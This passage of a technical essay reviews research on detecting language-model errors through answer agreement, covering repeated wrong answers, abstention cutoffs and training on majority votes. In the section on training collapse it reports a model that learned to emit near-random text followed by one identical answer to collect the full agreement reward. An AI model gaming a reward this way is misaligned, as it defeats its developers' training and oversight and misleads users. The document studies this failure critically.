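These results can't be compared directly with BMC's, because none of the question sets are the same and BMC's best results are on mathematics. Testing all three on the same answers would be useful, especially since semantic entropy, which also relies on agreement, did poorly here.

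Both detectors need training answers marked right or wrong. A language model marked the answers for DeMTS, so its mistakes could affect both the training and the test. How well the detectors work also depends on the kind of question they were trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on another, the average AUROC was 0.735 for DeMTS and 0.729 for DynHD.

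## When do agreement and truth come apart?

Agreement is a misleading sign of truth when a model repeats a wrong answer or changes a right one. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, "What is a third divided by a half?" It answered 6, but the right answer is two thirds. Ten more samples had a semantic entropy of 0, which means the grouping program treated all ten as the same answer.

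Only six of those samples reach an answer, which is 6 each time. The other four stop before giving a result, and two of them had correctly written a third as 1/3, so they might have ended in two thirds. The entropy of 0 therefore overstates the agreement. But the six complete samples would pass every comparison of final answers, numbers and meaning, because they all end in 6, contain the numbers 3 and 0.5, and describe the same calculation. They are wrong because the model read "a third" as 3, though it then did the arithmetic correctly.

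Some apparent cases of samples agreeing on a wrong answer are not real ones. Ji and colleagues give four other examples of supposedly wrong answers with an entropy of 0. In three of them, the answer was right or close to it and was wrongly marked as an error. In the fourth, the first answer was "quinoline", but all ten samples gave the correct answer, quinine. The entropy was 0 because the samples agreed with each other, but comparing them with the first answer would have exposed the error.

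### What an agreement score cannot distinguish

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, giving the same correct answer to one every time and the same wrong answer to the other. A score that depends only on which outputs agree must be the same for both. Sampling more outputs doesn't help if they agree too, and better comparisons only confirm the agreement more reliably. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) similarly argue in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that, without outside knowledge, a detector can measure only how confident or consistent a model is.

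This puts a ceiling on the AUROC. Let a be the share of right answers for which all the second versions agree, and let b be the same share for wrong answers. If full agreement gets the best score, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − b + ab/2.

A wrong answer with full agreement ties with the right answers that also have full agreement and ranks above all the others. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers have full agreement, the AUROC can't exceed 0.835.

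Agreement is still useful in that case. If 70 of 100 answers are right, accepting only those with full agreement leaves 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5%. But the score can't distinguish the 9 wrong answers from the 63 right ones.

The argument doesn't cover scores that use other information, such as token probabilities or the model's internal states. It also holds only for the second versions that someone has tried. Asking "What is 1/3 ÷ 1/2?" would remove the phrase that Llama misread, so it might well produce a different answer. Ichihara and colleagues' results for LLaDA showed that changing how much of an answer a method masks can have the same effect.

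A rewording that makes wrong answers agree less often may not help detect them, because it can do the same to right answers. If a new kind of rewording lowers the agreement rate from 0.9 to 0.7 for right answers (a) and from 0.3 to 0.1 for wrong ones (b), the AUROC of a yes-or-no match stays at 0.8, because it depends only on a − b.

### How common are repeated errors?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller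 models, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on the two kinds of error, using four models and both sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
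| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The selection almost guarantees that semantic entropy's scores collapse. Every wrong answer in the last column has full agreement, so b is 1 and the ceiling is a/2, which can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight results are slightly higher, presumably because the detector drew or grouped its samples differently.

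The probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values for answers already marked right or wrong, is more informative. It did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones but remained well above chance. A repeated error can therefore differ from a repeated truth in ways that are not visible in the wording of the answers.

The number of self-consistent errors found depends on how the researchers varied the conditions. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which produces fairly similar answers, and didn't reword the questions. Some of the wrong answers they counted would probably change under a new wording, as ChatGPT's answer about 3691 did in the SAC3 tests.

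Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompt. One of their multiple-choice questions, from the medical benchmark Med-HALT, describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and being tested for Lyme disease. When they shuffled the options, Llama3-8B changed its answer. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was also an option. An ordinary test, which asks each question once, would mark both models wrong but would not show that only Llama3-8B-Instruct answered consistently.

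For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of questions for which at least two prompts led to different answers. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, but Llama2's answers varied on 61% of questions and Llama3's on 31%. On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, the largest model in each family varied on 17% to 23% of questions, and most errors persisted across prompts. The results from the two benchmarks aren't strictly comparable, because for TruthfulQA the researchers shuffled the worked examples in the prompt, which may affect an answer less than shuffling its options.

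They also tested whether four detectors, including perplexity and a version of SelfCheckGPT, respond to correctness or to consistency. For each of 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over right answers and over wrong ones, then used a statistical test to see whether the averages differed. They did the same for answers that persisted across prompts and answers that didn't. Across the four detectors and three benchmarks, scores differed significantly by consistency in 11 of 12 tests and by correctness in 6 of 12.

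Half of the tests found a difference between right and wrong answers, so Ganesh and colleagues go too far in concluding that the techniques detect consistency, not correctness. The tests also show only whether there is an average difference, not how well a detector separates individual answers. But none of the four detectors distinguished right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, the benchmark with the most persistent errors, as expected from the limiting argument.

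#### Errors that some rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues tested whether any rewording of a question recovers the right answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, with up to 30 rewordings of each and several instructions and temperatures. If the model answered at least one variant correctly, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. If the model answered every variant wrongly and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation.

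With ten rewordings, 62% of the original errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once.

Comparing a model's answers can expose a confabulation if the answers vary, as when the model invents a different birthday each time. A semantic illusion can be hard to catch. On the median question of this type, Llama answered only 13% of the rewordings correctly, and Gemma 17%. At 13%, five independent rewordings would all fail to produce the right answer about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). If the model gave the same wrong answer each time, the check would accept that answer.

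The share of confabulations can only fall as researchers add rewordings, because a single right answer reclassifies the question. That answer could be a lucky guess, so the test doesn't prove that the model knew it. Kim and colleagues found that the labels changed little beyond about ten rewordings.

Inviting doubt had a much larger effect. When some of the prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell from 36% of the errors to 4%, and errors with expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. Many persistent errors therefore depend on the prompt asking only for an answer. Adding a prompt that invites doubt to a consistency check might expose these errors, but it might also make the model doubt right answers. These figures don't show whether it would, because they include only questions that the model first got wrong.

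The confabulations that remained after the invitation were harder to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of them on average, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. Results varied so much between detectors that the average is of little use for judging any particular one.

#### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long text, a false statement can make later errors more stable. If a biography wrongly says that someone studied at Oxford, the model may go on to name an Oxford college with little uncertainty. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy for unsupported claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy averaged 0.255 for the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.167 for the unsupported claims directly after it. Entropy fell by between 28% and 34% in all four models, and the later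 claims were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

The fall was slightly steeper in the larger models, but the largest had only 8 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to much bigger ones. The averages also don't show how many claims a detector would miss. Measuring that would require comparing the later false claims with true claims in the same position.

Chakrabarti's wider claim that bigger models are less reliable refers to how much accuracy declines within an answer. On one set of questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose by 153% between the start and end of its answers, from 11% to about 28%. The smallest model's rate rose by only 14%, from 63% to about 72%. The larger model was still far more accurate than the smallest at the end of its answers.

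A consistency check on a long text should therefore generate the whole text again, as SelfCheckGPT does, and not only the next sentence.

### Right answers that change

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often rewording changes the result. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and the researchers discarded near-copies and any that failed two separate checks of meaning. They turned off random sampling.

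The mark for the original question differed from the most common mark across all its wordings for up to 23% of questions. These differences often didn't show up in overall accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B answered 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly by either measure, yet the two marks differed for 23.1% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, because the factual questions had a separate mark for declining to answer.

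Stronger models were steadier on mathematics. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the questions right in their original wording, and the mark for that wording differed from the most common mark across wordings on only 3.1% of questions. But on 15.1% of questions, at least one wording led to a different mark from the others.

Those two figures lead to very different false alarm rates. Suppose GPT-4.1 answers 1,000 such questions, 940 of them correctly. A strict check, which flags an answer if any rewording changes the result, flags at least 150 answers. Only 60 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so at least 90 of the flags are false alarms. A majority check flags an answer only if it differs from the majority result. The second row of the table follows from the published accuracies.

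| Flag the answer if | Right answers flagged, out of 940 | Wrong answers flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Any wording changes the result | At least 90 | At most 60 |
| The majority result is different | About 18 | About 13 |

The majority check would also flag wrong answers that change to a different wrong number, which these marks don't count. Even so, it probably misses many errors. The strict check may catch more of them, but most of the answers it flags would be right. This problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer of their answers are wrong.

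Some of the 15.1% may come from faulty rewordings. Human readers judged between 92% and 98% of the rewordings equivalent to the original, depending on the question set. If 3% of rewordings changed the question, a set of five would have a 14% chance of containing at least one faulty rewording. Average accuracy across wordings on GSM8K also fell by 3 to 6 percentage points for strong and weak models alike. This could be because all the models faced the same faulty questions, or because they had seen the original questions in training. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter screen with several judges didn't change their conclusions.

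### Asking a different model

A second model may not make the same mistake as the first. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them.

Other studies found much more overlap in models' wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

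The two percentages measure different things. The 87% covers only cases in which several models are wrong, and they have few wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% also covers questions that the second model gets right, and it counts a match only if that model repeats the same free-form error consistently. For a check, the important figure is

share of errors repeated = share the second model also gets wrong × share of those with the same wrong answer.

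If the second model also fails on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 87% of those, about 44% of the first model's errors will pass the agreement check.

The choice of model therefore matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer or base architecture, or are similar in size. On one benchmark with three wrong options per question, when two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, so two of the best models may provide less independent evidence than one would hope.

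*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents a detector called Finch-Zk, which is built on this idea. It sends varied versions of a prompt to several models, then uses a judging model to compare each sentence of the original answer with every new answer. Finch-Zk scores each comparison as SelfCheckGPT does and flags the whole answer if any sentence's weighted average is high enough.

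On 847 answers with human labels, Finch-Zk had an F1 score of 65.1 for whole answers when several models wrote the comparison answers, and 62.0 when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote them all. Using several models mainly reduced false alarms. It raised precision (the share of flagged answers that contain errors) from 77.2% to 83.8%, but raised recall (the share of faulty answers caught) only from 51.8% to 53.2%. Finch-Zk still missed almost half of the faulty answers, including any whose errors all the models shared.

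Tan and colleagues instead gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's internal values. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.825 with a probe on the original model, 0.874 with one on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.879 with both. A probe on Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.869, so most of the improvement over the original probe seems to come from using a much larger model rather than a different family. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama to the original probe still helped a little. The method requires a set of marked answers and access to both models' internal values.

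### Changing the context

Another way to try to change an answer that a model keeps giving is to add an irrelevant sentence before the question, without rewording it. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) calls its version Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. In one example, a problem about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace follows a sentence saying that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. The added sentence fits the topic but doesn't affect the answer.

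C3 compares the answers given with and without such sentences:

C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original question, answers with added context),

where D measures how different the two collections are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues drew 30 answers in each condition. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 16 models.

| Question set | Same question again | Reworded question | Added context (C3) |
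|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, short arithmetic problems | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| FActScore, long factual texts | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval, programming | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| MMLU, high-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Added context did best on all six, and rewording did worse than asking the same question again. Wu and colleagues attribute this to rewordings that change the meaning. Added context avoids that risk because it leaves the question's wording unchanged. But C3 needs 60 answers per question, so a fair comparison would give the other methods 60 as well.

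A model that is only guessing can also score high on C3, because C3 measures whether the collection of answers changes between conditions, not whether the answers agree. For example, a model that guessed evenly among four options in both conditions would produce two similar collections and score close to 1.

C3 didn't eliminate repeated errors either. Changing the context won't expose a misconception that is the same in every context. When Wu and colleagues plotted each question's average C3 score against the models' accuracy, they found a group of questions with high scores and low accuracy. The statistics questions included a large cluster of these, which may explain why C3 helped so little there.

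### Calculators and outside sources

A calculator can catch an error that a model repeats, because the calculator's result doesn't depend on the model. If the model keeps answering that 9 × 2 is 20, the calculator still gives 18. But the model still has to choose the calculation. In the division example, entering 3 ÷ 0.5 into a calculator would confirm the wrong answer of 6. Catching that error requires checking that "a third" became 1/3.

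Retrieved documents can correct false facts in a similar way if the search finds the right document. Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to the prompts and found fewer persistent errors and more answers that were right under every wording. But some persistent errors became inconsistent ones. The search often retrieved different documents for different wordings, and answers varied most on those questions. A consistency check on such a system may therefore flag a right answer because the retrieved documents changed.

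In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, even though these were the errors that most needed it. Methods without outside knowledge corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often wasn't what the model was missing.

### How agreement compares with other signals

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 sets of questions and tasks under the same conditions. The results of earlier studies were hard to compare because they used different models, prompts and labels. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three detectors compare five sampled answers. SAPLMA is a probe that reads the model's internal values.

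| Detector | Question answering | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.657 | 0.747 | 0.629 | 0.626 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.554 | 0.665 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.666 | 0.602 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.932 |

No type of detector was best everywhere. SAPLMA led in all four columns for this model, but on mathematics with Qwen3-14B, word overlap scored 0.824 and SAPLMA scored 0.772. SelfCheckGPT, which had done well on mathematics with Llama, fell to 0.611.

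Semantic entropy was little better than guessing on mathematics for both Llama models in the main tests. This is probably partly because it groups whole solutions by meaning, which separates solutions that reach the same result by different routes. Agreement can still be useful for mathematics, since SelfCheckGPT did well on the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark doesn't include a detector that compares only the final answers, which would be the most natural choice for these problems.

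Perplexity did better than all three agreement-based detectors on question answering and tool use, so probability isn't always the weaker signal. In tool use, the model writes a command for another program, usually in a fixed format. That leaves less room for harmless changes of wording, which may be why low probability is a better sign of error there than in ordinary prose.

The comparison favours SAPLMA in one respect. Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each set, so it learned from marked answers to the same kinds of question. Perplexity and the agreement-based detectors need no marked answers.

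## What should be done with an answer that fails the check?

To use a score, someone has to set a cutoff and decide what happens to answers below it. Ruan and colleagues accept an answer if its BMC score is above 0.75. They chose this cutoff because it gave the best F1 score on a separate set of GSM8K problems, where right answers scored about 0.85 on average and wrong ones about 0.60.

### Right answers among the rejected

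Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 705 right, which is LLaDA's rate on GSM8K. The paper gives minimums of 85% for the share of answers above the cutoff that are right and 80% for the share of right answers that score above it. At those minimums, the cutoff accepts 564 right answers and about 100 wrong ones. It rejects 141 right answers and about 195 wrong ones, so about 42% of the rejected answers were right.

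The other columns of the table show hypothetical cases where the model is right more or less often, but the cutoff still accepts 80% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Model right 24.4% of the time | 70.5% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 195 | 564 | 760 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 255 | 100 | 17 |
| Right answers rejected | 49 | 141 | 190 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 501 | 195 | 33 |
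| Share of accepted answers that were right | 43% | 85% | 98% |
| Share of rejected answers that were right | 9% | 42% | 85% |

Most rejections are false alarms with the strongest model, while more than half of the accepted answers are wrong with the weakest, whose accuracy matches LLaDA's on MATH. Ruan and colleagues say that a cutoff of 0.75 works on other benchmarks without retuning, but a user who wants 85% of accepted answers to be right would probably need a higher one for MATH.

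### Setting the cutoff by cost

The F1 score ignores what each mistake costs. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a rule published by Chow in 1970, which is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the costs. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and silence scores 0, answering pays when

p > c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 0.5 if c is 1 and 0.9 if c is 9. A BMC score of 0.75 does not mean there is a 75% chance that the answer is right, so a user needs some marked answers to find out how often answers with a given score are right.

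The same reasoning applies to the rejected answers as a group. At 70.5% accuracy, withholding all 336 is better than releasing them if a wrong answer loses more than 0.72 points (141/195). At 95% accuracy, it is better only if a wrong answer loses more than about 5.7 points.

Some users would rather set a limit on the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate at each possible cutoff on answers already marked right or wrong, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive cutoff whose total stays under the limit. For example, if 75 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 18%, so that cutoff would fail a 15% limit. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble those used to choose the cutoff.

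### Withholding, reviewing and recalculating

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also reduces the number of errors that reach the user, so a drop in that number doesn't show that a check works. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) therefore compares the share of withheld answers that were wrong with the model's overall error rate. In the GSM8K example, 58% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 29.5% of all answers, so a withheld answer was about twice as likely to be wrong as one chosen at random.

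Withholding answers that fail the check also hides some right answers from users, a loss that *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls "lost value". One version of the paper's method, which has a model question its answer before committing to it, cut wrong answers by about 4 percentage points but withheld 11.3% of answers, or nearly three for every error avoided.

If rejected answers go to a human reviewer, the correct ones among them aren't lost. If the reviewer also corrected every mistake in the 336 rejected answers, accuracy would rise from 70.5% to 90%. The remaining 100 wrong answers passed the check, so the reviewer would never see them. With the model that is 95% accurate, the reviewer would read 223 answers to find 33 errors. That is tedious, but 223 answers chosen at random would contain only about 11 errors.

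False alarms do little harm when a calculator can redo the sum, because rechecking a correct answer takes almost no work. That is also little enough work that it makes sense to run the calculator on every answer, since an error that stays the same across rewordings passes the check.

### Generating another answer

Ruan and colleagues also use the BMC score to decide when the model should try again. If an answer scores above 0.75, the process stops. Otherwise the model writes a new answer to the same question, up to ten answers in total. If none passes, the user gets the one with the highest score. The table shows LLaDA's accuracy in percent.

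| Method | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 70.5 | 24.4 | 83.2 | 24.8 |
| Most confident of ten answers | 71.1 | 23.8 | 82.1 | 22.3 |
| Highest BMC score of ten answers | 78.7 | 29.0 | 85.2 | 26.6 |
| Self-consistency with ten answers | 79.4 | 28.2 | 88.7 | 27.9 |
| Resampling until one passes | 79.5 | 27.6 | 87.2 | 26.1 |
| Average answers used when resampling | 3.3 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

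On GSM8K, resampling is as accurate as a vote over ten answers and uses about a third as many answers. It takes about 3,600 steps per question, including the rebuilds, compared with 10,240 for the vote. A vote over three answers, which takes about as many steps as resampling, reaches only 74.3% accuracy. On the other three sets, the ten-answer vote is more accurate by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, so the advantage of resampling there is that it takes fewer steps.

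Resampling needed 3.3 answers per GSM8K question, and 79.5% of the results were right. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, it would have needed only about 1.5 answers, and 85% of the results would have been right. Hard questions probably explain much of the difference, because they fail repeatedly and each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. For example, if the model gets a question right only 10% of the time, then with the acceptance rates above, the first answer to pass would be right only 21% of the time.

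Dream gained little on mathematics, where its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 22.4% to 22.6% on MATH. It gained more on ARC-Challenge (74.7% to 81.0%) and GPQA (22.3% to 27.9%), but BMC may not be the cause, since simply taking the most confident of three answers gave similar accuracy (80.4% and 29.5%).

For Dream, every method that used three or ten answers had nearly the same accuracy on a given benchmark, but these results differed from the single-answer result by up to 7 points. Low temperature may again have made Dream's repeated answers nearly identical, and the single answers may come from a run with different settings. If the repeated answers were nearly identical, a user would do better to raise the temperature or reword the question than to try again.

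### Rewarding stability during training

A developer can also use the score to train the model. In reinforcement learning, Ruan and colleagues give each answer this reward:

reward = 1.5 + α × S if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

S is the BMC score, and α rises from 0.5 to 1.0 during training. In the duck problem, a solution that ends in $18 and scores 0.9 gets a reward of 1.95 at the start of training and 2.4 at the end. If it scores 0.4, it gets 1.7 at the start and 1.9 at the end. A solution that ends in $20 gets no reward, even if the model rebuilds it perfectly. If the reward were the BMC score alone, a $20 solution with a high score would get a larger reward than an $18 solution with a low score, and training would reinforce the error.

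This condition requires an answer key. BMC can score an answer without one, but this training can't.

The table compares LLaDA's accuracy after training that rewards only the final answer with its accuracy after training that also rewards stability.

| Answer length in tokens | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 76.5 → 78.3 | 32.6 → 36.6 | 83.1 → 85.5 | 36.2 → 36.4 |
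| 256 | 82.9 → 85.4 | 35.8 → 40.2 | 83.5 → 85.9 | 35.0 → 33.5 |
| 512 | 83.5 → 85.8 | 37.2 → 41.6 | 82.2 → 85.2 | 30.8 → 34.4 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, most consistently on MATH. The paper gives one number for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

Ruan and colleagues attribute the gains to favouring sound reasoning over lucky answers. But the ordinary reward is the same for all right answers, so any bonus that ranks them gives the model more to learn from. Testing a different bonus would show how much of the gain comes from stability. Rewarding stability could also teach a model to write out more than it needs to, since BMC gave a low score to a correct solution that skipped a step.

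### Training on agreement without an answer key

Several groups have trained models on agreement alone. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer each question 64 times, treats the most common answer as the label, and rewards answers that match it. Training uses the test questions themselves but not their true answers.

This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. On the MATH problems, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true answers. On GPQA, however, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

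The gain on AIME is surprising because the most common answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start. But 92% of the rewards were correct, which Zuo and colleagues explain by how scattered the wrong answers were. Most of them didn't match the label, so they correctly earned nothing. Suppose ten attempts at the duck problem give $20 twice, $18 once and seven other amounts once each. The label is $20, so the two wrong answers of $20 earn a reward and the right answer of $18 doesn't. The other seven answers are wrong and earn nothing, so 70% of the rewards are correct, but the model still learns to repeat only $20 on this question.

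He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe how such training feeds on itself. If the most common answer has probability p, a full update with the label held fixed would raise it to

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 would become 0.64 and then 0.83. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

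Collecting more votes doesn't help when the model favours the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this cause of error from bad luck in sampling. More samples reduce only the bad luck. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote of three samples is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

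#### Collapse during longer training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with the same method at first improved about as fast as one trained on true answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the full reward because its answers always agreed. They recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find the peak.

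He and colleagues tuned the training settings for stability, but a small Qwen model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems mattered more than the settings, since over 600 steps training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. In one test, the most common answer was wrong for almost all of the 32 training problems, yet accuracy on other benchmarks still improved. The model kept its wrong answers to the training problems, so better average accuracy doesn't show that any particular error has been corrected.

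In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems across three models and two benchmarks. They found that 21.6% of problems got worse and only 0.7% were newly learned. The declines were concentrated in weaker models. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, 53.8% of problems got worse, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

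Lin and colleagues describe these problems as going from correct to incorrect, which seems too strong. They also report that the Llama model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had ended up wrong every time on 53.8% of the problems, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%. Many of the declines must have been partial, unless the two figures come from different runs.

#### Attempts to prevent collapse

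Lin and colleagues use changes in the most common answer as a warning sign. These changes are frequent early in training and become rare as the model settles on an answer. For the Llama model on MATH, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples before the model settled and 3.3% afterwards. Their method weakens the rewards while the most common answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates once a disputed answer dominates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%.

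*Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement across reworded versions of a question and reports more stable training, though a wrong answer that stays the same across rewordings can still earn a reward.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) found that a large enough bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and kept more right answers among the samples. The bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right but lowered the accuracy of a single answer. They also proved that, in their model of training, encouragement that treats all answers alike can't turn a wrong majority into a right one, because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

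When answers are easy to check, training doesn't have to rely on agreement. He and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on puzzles that ask for a calculation that reaches a target number. Finding such a calculation is hard, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic, which the models did themselves. The share of puzzles they solved kept rising, but their judgments became less accurate around step 200 before recovering, so it would be safer to check the arithmetic with a calculator.
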